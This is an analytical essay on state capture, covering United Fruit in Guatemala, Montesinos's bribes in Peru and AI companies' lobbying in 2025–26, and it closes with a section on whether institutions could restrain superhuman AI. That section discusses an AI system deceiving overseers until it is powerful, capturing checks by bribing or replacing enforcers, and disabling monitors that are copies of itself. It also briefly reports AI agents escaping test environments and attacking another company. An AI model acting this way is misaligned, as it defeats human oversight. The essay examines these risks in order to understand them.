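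The response to Decree 900 suggests that Washington worried most about communist influence. American aid officials called the law "constructive and democratic in its aims", and the CIA was helping peasants elsewhere to buy land. CIA analysts objected to the Guatemalan reform because thousands of new farmers would owe their land to communists.

Costa Rica is a rough comparison. *The Ambassador in Costa Rica (Hill) to the Department of State* (1953) reports that the country's president, José Figueres, wanted half of United Fruit's profits there and had a long-range plan for expropriation. Figueres was an anti-communist, and the United States did not overthrow him. However, he had not taken the company's land, so the two cases differ in more than ideology.

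These explanations can all be partly true. The company's publicity may have made officials more afraid of Arbenz, and its refusal to compromise helped push him towards the communists. But when the company asked for help in 1950, it got little. Washington acted after the Korean War had hardened its view of communism and the land reform had strengthened Arbenz's communist allies. On this evidence, United Fruit greatly influenced American policy but probably did not capture it, because the government would probably have moved against Arbenz anyway, though perhaps not as early as 1954.

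The minutes of June 1954 are among the best evidence of motives, because the speakers were talking in private and favoured a step that would hurt the company. The CIA's files are less useful for this because, as Cullather warns, they show how the agency ran the operation but only indirectly why the State Department and the White House wanted it. The CIA had more than 180,000 pages on Guatemala and released about 1,400 with his study in 1997. Censors cut parts of his passages on Bernays and Corcoran. Cullather left aside the operation's receipts and ledgers, which might show whether United Fruit paid for any of it, because tracing the money could have taken years.

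## Peru: the prices paid to judges, politicians and broadcasters

Vladimiro Montesinos captured the Peruvian state from within. He ran the national intelligence service under President Alberto Fujimori, who governed from 1990 to 2000, and used its money to bribe judges, politicians and television owners. He filmed the bribes and made recipients sign for them. Unlike in Guatemala, these receipts are the main evidence of capture, and his records are rare direct evidence of what he paid to disable each check on the government.

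### An archive of bribes

Montesinos had left the army in disgrace, accused of selling secrets to the United States, and then worked as a lawyer for Colombian drug dealers. Fujimori was a political novice with no party behind him, and Montesinos could deal with the generals for him. Fujimori closed Congress and suspended the constitution in 1992, then won re-election in 1995. By the late 1990s, Montesinos's main task was to get him a third term, although the constitution allowed only two.

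In *How to Subvert Democracy*, McMillan and Zoido (2004) reconstructed the payments Montesinos made from 1998 to 2000. They used bribe receipts from a Peruvian journalist, transcripts covering 66 of his meetings, congressional reports, testimony from his subordinates, and their own interviews with prosecutors and former officials. Montesinos had dealt with more than 1,600 people.

Montesinos taped his own crimes to keep track of who had promised what and to prove that the people he bribed were guilty too. The tapes could also have destroyed President Fujimori, which made it dangerous for him to dismiss Montesinos.

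No court would have enforced Montesinos's contracts, so he usually paid by the month to give people a reason to keep to them. Under his contract with the television station Channel 2, he paid $500,000 a month for control of its news. He could review each day's news before it aired, and the station needed his written approval to broadcast anything about politics. Each month the station gave him a letter of credit for the same amount, which he would destroy once it had done as it promised.

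The archive has large gaps. Congress holds more than 1,600 tapes but has released only a fraction, and many Peruvians believe that Fujimori took several hundred with him when he fled. Early in 2001 a judge said that investigators had reviewed only 70 of the 700 most important tapes, according to the National Catholic Register's *Peru's 'Videomania' Reveals Widespread Corruption*. The known prices come from deals that happened to become public, and some are based on statements by people who were bargaining for shorter sentences.

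### What each check cost

The table gives McMillan and Zoido's estimates in dollars per month.

| Check | Typical bribe | Total for the check |
|---|---|---|
| Senior judges | 5,000 to 10,000 | about 250,000 for all judges |
| Politicians | 5,000 to 20,000 | less than 300,000 |
| Television channels | 500,000 to 1.5 million | more than 3 million |

A senior judge's bribe was two or three times the official salary. A member of Congress earned about $4,500 a month, plus the same amount for expenses. One opposition member, Ruby Rodríguez de Aguilar, held out for three weeks and got $50,000 a month. Fujimori's allies took money as well, including his last prime minister, who confessed to receiving an extra $30,000 a month.

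McMillan and Zoido say that a typical television owner received about a hundred times as much as a politician. That ratio fits Channel 4, which had the most viewers and received $1.5 million a month, compared with $15,000 for a congressman. For Channel 2, the ratio would be about 33. Total payments are a better guide to the cost of subverting an entire check on power, and the total for television was at least ten times the total for Congress.

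Some of the totals are rough. The receipts support only about $100,000 a month for judges, and the rest of the estimate assumes that 26 other judges, whom a former collaborator of the regime named, took similar or smaller sums. The figures for Channel 5 are also inconsistent. The paper describes its monthly fee as similar to Channel 2's, but also lists a $9 million contract, the same amount as Channel 4's six-month contract. The three biggest channels therefore cost either $2.5 million a month or, if Channel 5's contract also ran for six months, $3.5 million. Neither problem changes the ranking, because even if the judges cost twice the estimate, television would have cost at least five times as much.

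### Majorities and holdouts

McMillan and Zoido's first explanation for the difference is that Montesinos needed only some of the politicians and judges but all of the widely watched channels.

Fujimori's party won 51 of the 120 seats in Congress in 2000, ten short of a majority. Montesinos bribed twelve opposition members to change parties, which gave him 63 votes, and five others to stay in their parties as informants. He could ignore the remaining 52. With two votes to spare, no single defector could threaten the majority, so he paid little for each vote, as in Dal Bó's committee model.

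Three of the five Supreme Court judges were enough to decide a case, so Montesinos did not need to bribe all five. In the lower courts, he had some power to choose which judge heard a case, so he could send sensitive cases to judges he had already bribed.

A single television channel could damage Montesinos even if the others stayed silent. Suppose that silence from all three large channels was worth $6 million a month to him, and silence from only two was worth nothing. If two owners had agreed to take $1 million each, the third could demand almost $4 million, because Montesinos would still do better to pay than to lose control of the news. The other two could bargain the same way, so the owners would end up with a large share of the $6 million. If a congressman asked for $4 million, Montesinos could bribe a colleague instead.

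The second explanation is that television can help citizens act together against a government. Citizens can remove a government if enough of them take part, but few will take the risk unless they expect others to join in. A television broadcast tells people about an abuse and also lets them know that everyone else has heard about it. On this view, judges and opposition politicians need publicity to be effective, while the press can still act after the other checks have failed.

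Montesinos's behaviour supports this reading. He met the television owners every day at 12:30 to plan the evening news and measured how much time each programme gave each side. He worried much less about serious newspapers. He dismissed *El Comercio*, which printed 80,000 copies, because Channel 4 reached two million people. At a meeting in 1999, one of his generals said, "If we do not control the television we do not do anything."

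### The tape on Canal N

The one television channel Montesinos did not try to bribe was Canal N, a cable news service owned by the newspaper *El Comercio*. Its monthly fee limited it to tens of thousands of subscribers, so he may have thought it too small to matter. He may also have expected its owners to refuse, since their family had controlled the newspaper for a century and valued its reputation.

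In 2000 Montesinos's bookkeeper, Matilde Pinchi Pinchi, took a tape from his office. It showed him handing Alberto Kouri, an opposition congressman, $15,000 to join Fujimori's party. Two other opposition congressmen showed the tape at a press conference in a Lima hotel on 14 September. Montesinos ordered the television owners to play the story down and warned them that they would fall with him, but Canal N, a subscription channel, showed the tape over and over. Activists put up large screens in the streets for people who did not subscribe. The bribed channels then began to show the tape too, perhaps because so many of their viewers already knew about it.

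Two days after the first broadcast, Fujimori promised to dismantle the intelligence service and hold new elections in which he would not stand. The institutions that Montesinos had bought changed more slowly. Fox News' *Timeline* records that the judiciary shelved a corruption investigation against him on 26 September, twelve days after the broadcast, and that an attorney general who had always protected him stayed in office until November. The opposition gained control of Congress on 16 November, and three days later Fujimori, who was in Japan, announced his resignation. This sequence fits the argument that judges and legislators depend on publicity to act as checks, since those checks recovered after the broadcast.

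One independent channel had not been enough to stop Fujimori. Canal N had been on the air since 1999 and had already shown an opposition press conference that the other channels ignored. In February 2000 *El Comercio* accused Fujimori's coalition of forging more than a million signatures to register him as a candidate, but he still began a third term in July. The tape did more damage because viewers could see the money change hands. Montesinos had been able to answer written allegations with denials and smears. Kouri said the cash was a personal loan from the head of the secret police, which probably helped to spread the story.

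The government was also weaker by then. Economic growth had averaged only 1.2 per cent a year from 1998 to 2000, and the rigged election had set off street protests. A later article, *The Fall of the Alberto Fujimori Government*, argues that the regime's own electoral and institutional rules contributed to its fall. In Ukraine, by contrast, President Leonid Kuchma survived the release in 2000 of secret recordings on which he ordered officials to harass opponents and manipulate voting. Thousands of people protested, but he waited them out. The Ukrainian recordings were audio only, and Kuchma controlled the main newspapers and television channels.

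Venezuelan police later arrested Montesinos, and Peruvian courts convicted him of corruption and of involvement in killings by an army death squad. In November 2026 a court rejected his request to combine two of his sentences for the killings, so he will stay in prison until 2037, according to La Prensa Austral's *Confirman que Vladimiro Montesinos, exasesor de Alberto Fujimori, continuará en prisión* (2026). Alberto Fujimori's daughter Keiko is now president.

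### Does a high price mean a strong check?

McMillan and Zoido infer from the bribes that television was the strongest check on the government. But the size of a bribe also depends on how little the recipient would accept, so it shows only the minimum that the favor was worth to Montesinos. Channel 4's silence was worth at least the $1.5 million he paid for it, but he might have been willing to pay a judge far more than $10,000 for a ruling.

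The seizure of Channel 2 shows how large the gap between payments to judges and offers to broadcasters could be. In 1997 the station reported on Montesinos's tax returns and on the torture of intelligence agents. Its majority owner, Baruch Ivcher, was an Israeli who had become a Peruvian citizen. He told Felch and Montgomery, in *Vladimiro Montesinos and the Art of the Bribe*, that he had refused $19 million from Montesinos's emissaries for control of his news programme. The government then took away his citizenship, without which he could not legally own a television station, and a compliant judge gave control to minority shareholders who were friendly to Montesinos. The bribe records list $5,000 for one judge connected with the Ivcher case and two payments of $3,000 to another. If those payments helped to secure the ruling, Montesinos's allies gained control of the station for a small fraction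 of what Ivcher said he was offered.

The seizure also led to demonstrations in Lima and a critical resolution in the US House of Representatives. Peru withdrew from the jurisdiction of the Inter-American Court of Human Rights, which had taken up the case. These consequences help to explain why Montesinos preferred to pay the other owners, and why they could ask for so much. Two years after the seizure, he was still paying Channel 2's new controllers $500,000 a month.

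McMillan and Zoido agree that the checks depend on each other. In their account, controlling both the media and the courts is worth more to the captor than controlling the media alone, and controlling the courts alone is worth nothing. For example, the three values might be 10, 6 and 0. The Ivcher case suggests that 6 may be too high for the media alone, because Montesinos would have had more trouble controlling the media without compliant judges.

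Judges were also cheap to bribe because the government had already weakened them. After the 1992 coup it gained control over appointments, and in 1995 it created "provisional" judges whom it could dismiss. By 1997, 73 per cent of judges were provisional. They could lose their jobs for refusing a bribe, so bribes did not need to be large. The low price is therefore better evidence that insecure tenure weakens courts than that courts matter little. The records begin in 1998, so nobody knows what a judge with secure tenure would have cost.

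Television owners were also richer than judges, and a few thousand dollars a month would hardly have interested them. McMillan and Zoido doubt that this is the whole explanation, because the channels were heavily in debt. Channels 2 and 4 together owed one bank about $13 million. But such debts may also have raised the price, because the owners needed large sums to repay them.

Risk also affects prices. A congressman could claim to have changed his mind about politics, while a newspaper that sold its front page might lose the reputation its business depended on. The owners who cared most about their reputation are missing from the price list because they did not sell. The list therefore leaves out Ivcher's refusals and any price that might have tempted the owners of Canal N, the check that did the most to bring down the government.

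Montesinos was also spending other people's money. His bookkeeper said the intelligence service was receiving $8 million to $9 million a month by 2000, some of it from state contracts and illegal arms deals. Montesinos haggled, but not very hard, and agreed when one congressman asked for $20,000 a month instead of $5,000. A captor on a tighter budget might have paid the same people less or used more force.

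The prices therefore support a narrower conclusion than McMillan and Zoido's. Television was the most expensive check to buy, and Montesinos thought it the most dangerous. A check is also harder to capture when a single holdout can act alone than when a majority must agree, provided the holdout has convincing evidence and enough people can see it. The South African newsrooms that shared the Gupta emails had the same advantage.

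### Favours and threats without receipts

Many of Montesinos's deals involved no cash. He arranged for a bank to refinance the debts of Channels 2 and 4, and in return solved a tax problem for the banker. The owner of Channel 13 fired a well-known critical journalist in exchange for help with his business and in court. One judge on the National Elections Board negotiated jobs for his wife and son and a US education for his daughter. State advertising rose by 52 per cent between 1997 and 1999, and the government let media companies pay overdue taxes by running free advertisements. Including these favours would probably raise the total for television more than the totals for judges and politicians.

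Threats are harder to price than bribes. Montesinos used hidden cameras in a brothel to collect material for blackmail, reportedly against military officers and others. *Attacks on the Press 2000* (2001), by the Committee to Protect Journalists (CPJ), describes threats and violence against some of the journalists he had not bribed. After a station in the port of Chimbote broadcast a poll unfavourable to Fujimori, tax officials gave its owner three days to produce his records or face a fine of about $45,000. He eventually took the station's critical news programme off the air. In Lima, four men tied up the columnist Fabián Salazar, cut his wrist with a saw and set fire to his office, shortly after he had received videos of Montesinos meeting election officials. Human Rights Watch (2000) reported death threats against several of the politicians who released the Kouri tape.

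Threats can replace part or all of a bribe, so a low price in Montesinos's records may mean that the recipient was afraid, and a missing price may mean that a threat was enough. Montesinos said on tape that killing prominent people would be clumsy, but the death squads he ran killed peasants and students, so anyone he approached had reason to take him seriously.

The army hardly appears in the price list, although it could have removed the government. Montesinos controlled promotions, and by 2000 his appointees held all 17 top military posts. Thirteen had been his classmates at the military academy, and one was his brother-in-law. They owed him their careers, so he did not need to pay them each month as he paid congressmen. But his control of promotions depended on President Fujimori, who forced the heads of the army, navy and air force to resign on 28 October 2000.

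## Political influence of AI companies

The companies that build frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models) mostly seek political influence lawfully and disclose much of what they spend, unlike Montesinos, whose payments were secret and illegal. The leading American ones are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Elon Musk's SpaceX, which owns xAI. Nvidia, which sells them chips, shares many of their interests.

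Lobbying and influence become capture only when institutions can no longer decide against AI companies on any important issue. The evidence from 2025 and 2026 shows a lot of lobbying and some influence, but no clear case of capture.

### What experts feared in 2024

Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, interviewed 17 experts about how industry might capture American AI policy. The experts worried mainly that the result would be no regulation, weak regulation, or rules that served some goals at the expense of others. Agenda-setting, or influencing what policymakers discuss, came up in 15 interviews, direct advocacy in 13, influence over academic research in 10, and control of the information that reaches policymakers in 9.

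The interviews record what informed people expected and do not measure how often it happened. Most of these channels are also open to campaigners who want stricter rules, so a company's use of one does not prove capture. The study also came out before the industry's political spending reached its present level. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026), a critical account by an advocacy group, dates the start of heavy spending on candidates and causes to late 2024.

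### Lobbying

Washington lobbyists earned almost $130 million from AI work in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government, with Microsoft, Meta and Google spending the most. *Generative Influence* (Tanglis and O'Grady, 2026) found that more than a quarter of all federal lobbyists were working on AI issues, though that count includes lobbyists for any client with an interest in the subject.

The newer companies' lobbying spending started small and grew quickly. Between the first quarter of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026, Anthropic's quarterly spending rose from $360,000 to $1.6 million and OpenAI's from $560,000 to $1 million, according to Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026). Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026) reports that Meta still spends far more, at $5.9 million in the third quarter of 2026. POGO's *Boom in Major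 AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) puts the combined total for OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia in that quarter at about $7.5 million, 61 per cent more than a year earlier.

AI companies spend little on lobbying relative to their size. Anthropic spent $3.53 million on federal lobbying in the first half of 2026, according to digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, a Norwegian summary of Financial Times reporting. The company raised $65 billion in a single funding round, and a hundred times its lobbying spending would be about half of one per cent of that. Low spending is not reassuring, however, if the companies have not needed to spend more to gain influence.

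Disclosures show how much companies spent on lobbying but not what it achieved. A better source is a draft federal AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers, which Politico published in October 2026. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) argued that the draft was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bill already before the House, and might make a dangerous model legally harder to stop than under existing law. If Congress had adopted the draft, that would have been evidence of considerable influence, but within two months members had proposed bills much stricter than both the draft and the FRONTIER Act.

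### Campaign money on both sides

AI companies and their backers disagree about regulation, and they financed opposing campaign groups in the 2026 midterm elections. The Leading the Future network wants a single federal law that overrides state laws. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) lists its main donors as the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and Anna Brockman, who together gave $25 million. Anthropic gave $40 million to the nonprofit behind a rival network, Public First, which wants binding rules for frontier developers.

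Gage counts $72.3 million of election spending by AI-focused super PACs, which can spend without limit if they stay independent of candidates. Groups on Leading the Future's side spent $27.9 million. Groups that wanted stricter rules, some financed by unions and technology workers, spent $44.4 million. Campaign spending therefore did not match one safety campaigner's statement to POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". The Campaign Legal Center gives a total of over $180 million because it counts contributions, including those to groups that do not disclose their donors.

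Leading the Future lost every competitive race it entered in the general election. Gage counts three such races, whereas *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Hashim, 2026) counts only the Senate race in South Carolina. The network's losing candidates were Republicans in a year when Democrats flipped more than 40 House seats. Public First's Democrats won and its Republicans mostly lost, so party explains the results better than AI policy does. Voters also went against data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, and these defeats for the industry are harder to attribute to party.

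A campaign group can also influence legislation without winning elections. A member of Congress might drop an amendment to avoid a hostile advertising campaign, and that influence would not appear in spending records. Hashim expects members to fear the industry's groups less after the midterms. But Leading the Future still has more than $20 million and has promised to return in 2028.

### Jobs, expertise and contracts

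The Revolving Door Project, an advocacy group that opposes such moves, has identified more than 100 senior Biden administration officials who later joined the AI industry, 22 of them at OpenAI. Most political appointees had to find new work when the administration ended, and the group acknowledges that the next administration may have pushed out others who had planned to stay. Officials who deal with AI companies can therefore expect well-paid jobs there, which gives them a reason not to antagonise those companies, though the count does not show that any of them favoured a future employer while in office.

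People with ties to AI investors have also worked in government. Scott Kupor, one of the leaders of the White House's AI task force, was a managing partner at Andreessen Horowitz, the investment firm whose founders financed Leading the Future. According to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026), Biden adviser Jason Matheny brought in staff with ties to a nonprofit that a major Anthropic investor had funded, and they pushed for policies Anthropic supported. These officials may have held the same views without those connections.

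Governments also rely on AI companies for expertise. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that AI is especially prone to capture because the technology changes fast, a few companies hold most of the resources, and lawmakers who know they lack expertise turn to those companies for advice. The companies can benefit from this without lying, by choosing which problems to explain. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also says that capture can happen without corruption, but points out that AI threatens lawyers, the healthcare industry and other established groups. These groups could also try to influence a central regulator, so a regulator that is hard on AI companies is not necessarily independent.

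Contracts and shareholdings might tie AI companies more closely to the government. OpenAI won a $200 million contract with the Defense Department in June 2025, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, has urged the government to take a stake of 1 to 5 per cent in the company, according to a Revolving Door Project profile. At the valuation of roughly $1.4 trillion that OpenAI was reportedly seeking in September 2026, such a stake would be worth $14 billion to $70 billion. If the government held that stake, a regulator who blocked an OpenAI product would reduce the value of a public asset.

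### Who chooses the evaluators

Outside evaluators test models for dangerous behaviour, and some now do so from inside the companies. In *An update on independent evaluators*, Anthropic (2026) announced that it would give six staff of the nonprofit METR access similar to its own employees'. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI (2026) described agreements with METR and three other organisations. These evaluators publish independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

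Publishing these terms makes it easier to notice if a company abuses them. But the evaluators still depend on the companies for access. An evaluator that expects to lose access after a harsh report has a reason to soften the report, even without a threat.

An accord that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Musk signed at the White House in September 2026 gives the companies more control. They later agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). The pledge is voluntary and sets no deadline for the auditors to finish. Each company can choose its own auditor and can apparently switch to a different one the next year. Two weeks before the accord, a coalition including Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) had asked the Senate for mandatory, independent audits and government-set standards.

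*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the accord as making self-regulation Washington's response to a run of safety failures. The companies got lenient terms, but they may not have needed to capture the government to get them. President Donald Trump increasingly treats American dominance in AI as central to his legacy, Basu reports, so he might have preferred light rules anyway. Historians of United Fruit have the same difficulty separating the company's influence from what the US government already wanted.

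### Investigations, a lawsuit and a blacklisting

The task force that deals with the companies has no budget or statutory authority, but one of its leaders, Andrew Ferguson, also chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law. *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026) reports that Ferguson opened an investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and METR over AI agents that had escaped their testing environments. By late October the FTC had issued civil subpoenas. A regulator that the companies controlled would probably not have investigated them. The inclusion of METR is less reassuring, because the investigation also burdens an organisation that checks on the companies.

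California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The Los Angeles Times (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, reported the state's claim that an attack by OpenAI's agents on another company was foreseeable because the safeguards were inadequate. No court has ruled on the claim. The suit is evidence that a company that won over the president would still have to deal with California, whose attorney general answers to the state's voters.

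The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic began when the company asked for assurances that the military would not use its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused and designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. In September 2026 a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold the designation. According to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (2026), a court in California had already found a parallel designation to be unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech.

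Anthropic had not captured the Pentagon, and the Pentagon did not depend on it heavily enough to accept its conditions, perhaps because other companies sold similar models. But the government was punishing Anthropic for trying to limit how the state used AI, not for putting the public in danger. As with the arrests of the Russian oligarchs, action against an AI company is evidence that the company does not control the institution taking the action, but it is weaker evidence that the institution is protecting the public.

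### Why there is still no federal law

Congress had passed no major law on frontier AI by early December 2026. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported that none of the 11 bills had reached the House floor by mid-September. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, describe three serious proposals. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. The MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside the companies, but most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months. The revised FRONTIER Act contains no binding federal safety standards.

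Companies that want no rules gain from the delay in regulation, and experts Wei and colleagues interviewed named a lack of regulation as one possible result of capture. Some of the delay was deliberate. Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring* describes a year in which opponents of regulation disrupted executive orders, tried to override state laws and stalled a federal framework.

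Even so, most bills on most subjects never pass Congress. Members had introduced at least 99 AI bills, and they disagreed about how strict to be and whether to override the states. Companies were also lobbying for different things. Blaming capture for the delay would require evidence that Congress would have acted without the companies' efforts, or that a committee chair had dropped a bill at a donor's request. The latest proposals are stricter than earlier ones, though one would expect them to be weaker if the companies' control were growing. Hashim thinks the midterms made a strong law much more likely, though the president would still have to sign it.

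### The companies' own account

The funders of this activity say they want good policy. Gage summarizes Leading the Future's backers as believing that regulation entrenches incumbents and helps China. According to Hashim, Anthropic has long argued that being a leading developer gives it a place in Washington's discussions, where it can push for rules against catastrophic risks. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed the White House accord but called it only "a start". Altman and Brockman have called for standards to ensure that people "remain in control of the future".

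The companies may sincerely believe these reasons and still benefit from the rules they propose. A costly testing requirement could prevent a disaster and also keep out smaller competitors, much as import quotas protected existing oil refiners in Stigler's example. A single federal law could spare companies from complying separately in fifty states and also remove the strictest state rules. The companies' motives therefore matter less than whether lawmakers can get advice elsewhere and reject what the companies propose.

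### What capture would look like

The clearest sign that influence had become capture would be AI companies controlling who runs the regulator. All three bills would place the regulator in a department whose secretary the president appoints and can dismiss. A company with enough influence over the president could then affect the regulator's decisions without approaching its staff, as the Guptas did with the boards of state companies. It would be a bad sign if candidates to run the regulator needed the companies' approval, or if its head lost the job soon after blocking a model.

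Similar signs of capture could appear in the evaluation of AI models. A company might replace an auditor after a critical report, or end an evaluator's access just before the evaluator tests a model likely to do badly. An agency might also keep using a model it had found unsafe because the agency could no longer work without it. Any federal law that overrode state rules would need scrutiny, even if there were good reasons for it, because anyone trying to capture regulators would have to win over only one instead of several.

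The best evidence against capture would be a regulator's decision that seriously harmed a company's interests, such as a refusal to let it release a new model. The company would presumably fight the decision in court and in Congress. If the decision stood and the officials who made it kept their jobs, the regulator would have shown that it could restrain the company.

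## Whether the cases bear on superhuman AI

Nobody has yet had to restrain an AI system more capable than every human organisation, so the case for trusting institutions to do it rests on a comparison with powerful agents that they already restrain. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Corporations and states can do far more than any individual.
2. Courts, elections, regulators and other checks nevertheless keep most of them within tolerable bounds.
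3. Superhuman AI would be similar enough to corporations and states for the same methods to work.
4. Institutions could therefore restrain superhuman AI.

State capture bears most directly on the second premise, because a captor is an agent that escaped its limits by taking over the checks on it. The methods captors used also bear on the third premise, since an AI system might lack some of the things captors relied on and not need others.

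### Two defences of institutions

In *Prefer Law to Values* (2009), the economist Robin Hanson compared humanity's future to retirement in a foreign country. A retiree would want low prices, some friends and a law that limited theft and violence, and would care much less about how the inhabitants answered a survey on their values. People living among far more capable robots would have few skills to sell, but they could live on what they owned if the robots respected their property. Hanson thinks this could last a long time if the robots used the same law to keep the peace with humans as they used among themselves. His post *Seek Peace, Not Values* adds that modest savings today could support many descendants if property rights stay secure.

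One reader replied that engineers who could make robots value obedience to the law could presumably give them other good values too. Another objected that the law would have to prevent centralised power effectively. Hanson had raised a version of this problem when he wrote that large numbers of immigrants to a democracy might vote to overturn the law under which the natives prospered. The retirement plan therefore works only as long as the robots cannot rewrite the law or choose who enforces it.

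The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor defend institutions differently in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They would object to the term "superhuman AI", because they see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people who have AI to help them. They distinguish capability from power, by which they mean the ability to change one's surroundings. They accept that capabilities may grow indefinitely, but want to stop capable systems from gaining power. Their methods include audits, circuit breakers that halt a system when it crosses a safety threshold, and the computer-security rule of "least privilege", which gives each user or program only the access its task requires. They expect existing controls, such as financial rules and safety regulation, to add further layers of protection.

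One of their examples is self-driving cars, which several regulators oversaw. Cruise lost its licence, which is partly why it fell behind Waymo, its more cautious rival. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, also from 2025, adds that many limits on AI's power lie outside the systems, so a system could not remove them by improving its own design. This argument does not assume that technical progress will be slow, so rapid progress does not refute it.

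Captors, however, specialise in removing external limits. President Zuma could weaken South Africa's revenue service without understanding tax law, because he could appoint the person who ran it. An agent cannot remove an external limit by improving itself, but the people who enforce that limit may still be bribed, threatened or replaced. The rule of least privilege would help if states applied it to themselves. South Africa did the opposite when it gave one minister exclusive power to appoint the directors of its electricity company.

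Narayanan and Kapoor also exclude military AI from their analysis, saying that it involves classified capabilities and needs separate study. This is a large gap for the question of state capture, because an army can make every other check irrelevant. *AI is not normal technology* (2026), a reply to their essay, accepts their points about misleading benchmarks and slow adoption but argues that they still understate how far AI could transform human life.

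### More capable than whom?

The first premise compares corporations with individuals, but individuals seldom have to restrain a corporation alone. Courts, tax agencies and police forces are organisations too, and they restrain corporations partly because the state behind them usually has more money and force than any company. A system more capable than any human organisation would have the advantage instead, so the third premise needs separate support.

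Guatemala in 1954 comes closest to such a reversal. Its courts and government had resisted United Fruit, but they could do little against the United States, which needed only the army to give way. A critic can fairly conclude that a much stronger agent may not need to capture many checks. A defender can answer that Washington's advantage came from its aircraft and the threat of invasion rather than greater intelligence, and that an AI system would have no such military power unless it acquired it or people gave it that power.

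Narayanan and Kapoor would add that the institutions would have AI too. A regulator could use one system to find what another was concealing, much as software companies use AI to find weaknesses before attackers do. This reply is good as long as the regulator's system serves the regulator's purposes. If the regulator rents it from the company under investigation, or if it is a copy of the system it is meant to watch, a single flaw or instruction could disable both. Buying more copies would not help, for the same reason that adding officials does not help when a single power appoints them all.

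### Ability, money and position

The captors in these cases were not obviously cleverer than their opponents. Vladimiro Montesinos had left the Peruvian army in disgrace, and the Guptas were businessmen who were friends with President Jacob Zuma. Critics of the institutional argument infer that if such people could take over many of the checks on power, a far more capable agent could take over all of them.

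A defender of the distinction between capability and power can draw the opposite lesson from the same facts. If captors did not win by superior ability, more ability might not have gained them much. They won through money and position, and usually got the position from somebody else. Montesinos depended on President Fujimori, the Guptas on President Zuma, and the Russian bankers on a government short of cash. A highly capable AI system with no budget, office or powerful friends would lack what these captors used.

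But ability can bring money and position, and it would have helped the captors in other ways. Montesinos dealt with more than 1,600 people, and his attention must have limited how many he could manage. Software could negotiate with thousands of people at once.

A more capable captor might have avoided some mistakes, by keeping fewer records than Montesinos and stealing more slowly than the Guptas. But greater discretion would not have saved Mikhail Khodorkovsky, because he faced a president who controlled the police and prosecutors. On this evidence, ability would protect a captor better from exposure than from a stronger rival.

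Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not be meaningfully better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. Even if they are right, that limit gives little protection against capture. Montesinos's bribes changed what was in congressmen's interests, so he did not have to persuade them to act against those interests.

An AI system might also gain a powerful position without subverting anyone. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a scenario in which firms and governments hand more and more decisions to AI because those that insist on human control fall behind their competitors. Narayanan and Kapoor think organisations will be more careful. They imagine a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it ignored traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, its owners would shut it down long before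 anyone trusted it with an important decision.

This works if conduct in minor jobs predicts conduct in major ones, but with people it often does not. Boris Berezovsky backed Vladimir Putin's rise and soon had to flee from him. An AI system might similarly behave well only until it had enough power that it no longer needed to. Narayanan and Kapoor regard such deception as an engineering problem and point out that developers can examine a system's internal workings. No one could examine Putin that way, so this is an advantage, though its value depends on how reliably the examination can detect a hidden aim.

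### Would AI systems restrain one another?

The defender's best historical evidence is that most known captures were partial, and that rivals or holdouts helped end them. If there were many AI systems with different aims, one that tried to take over might likewise face others with reasons to stop it. The reader who warned Hanson about centralised power hoped for this, and credited competition with taming human elites.

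A rival who weakens those who have captured a state may have no interest in protecting the public. Putin broke the Russian oligarchs' political power without strengthening the courts. Competition among AI systems would protect people only if some powerful competitor gained from keeping human courts or elections working.

It also matters a great deal whether the AI systems act separately or as one. Konstantin Sonin's model of the Russian rich can illustrate this, though it wasn't designed for AI. Suppose that humans have wealth of 1, AI systems have 99 between them, and all of them divide their wealth as the rich and poor families did in the Russian example.

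| Protection of property | Owners of the AI wealth | Capital humans end up with |
|---|---|---|
| Full | Any number | 0.5 |
| Weak | 99 separate systems with 1 each | 0.33 |
| Weak | One bloc with 99 | 0.003 |

When the systems are separate, each has the same claim as the humans, who lose only because everyone wastes resources on protection. A single bloc has 99 times the humans' capital and 99 times their protection, so its claim is 9,801 times as large. Such a dominant bloc might devote less to protection, which would leave humans somewhat better off than the table shows. Even so, Hanson's retirees would have good reason to care whether the AI systems around them competed or cooperated with each other.

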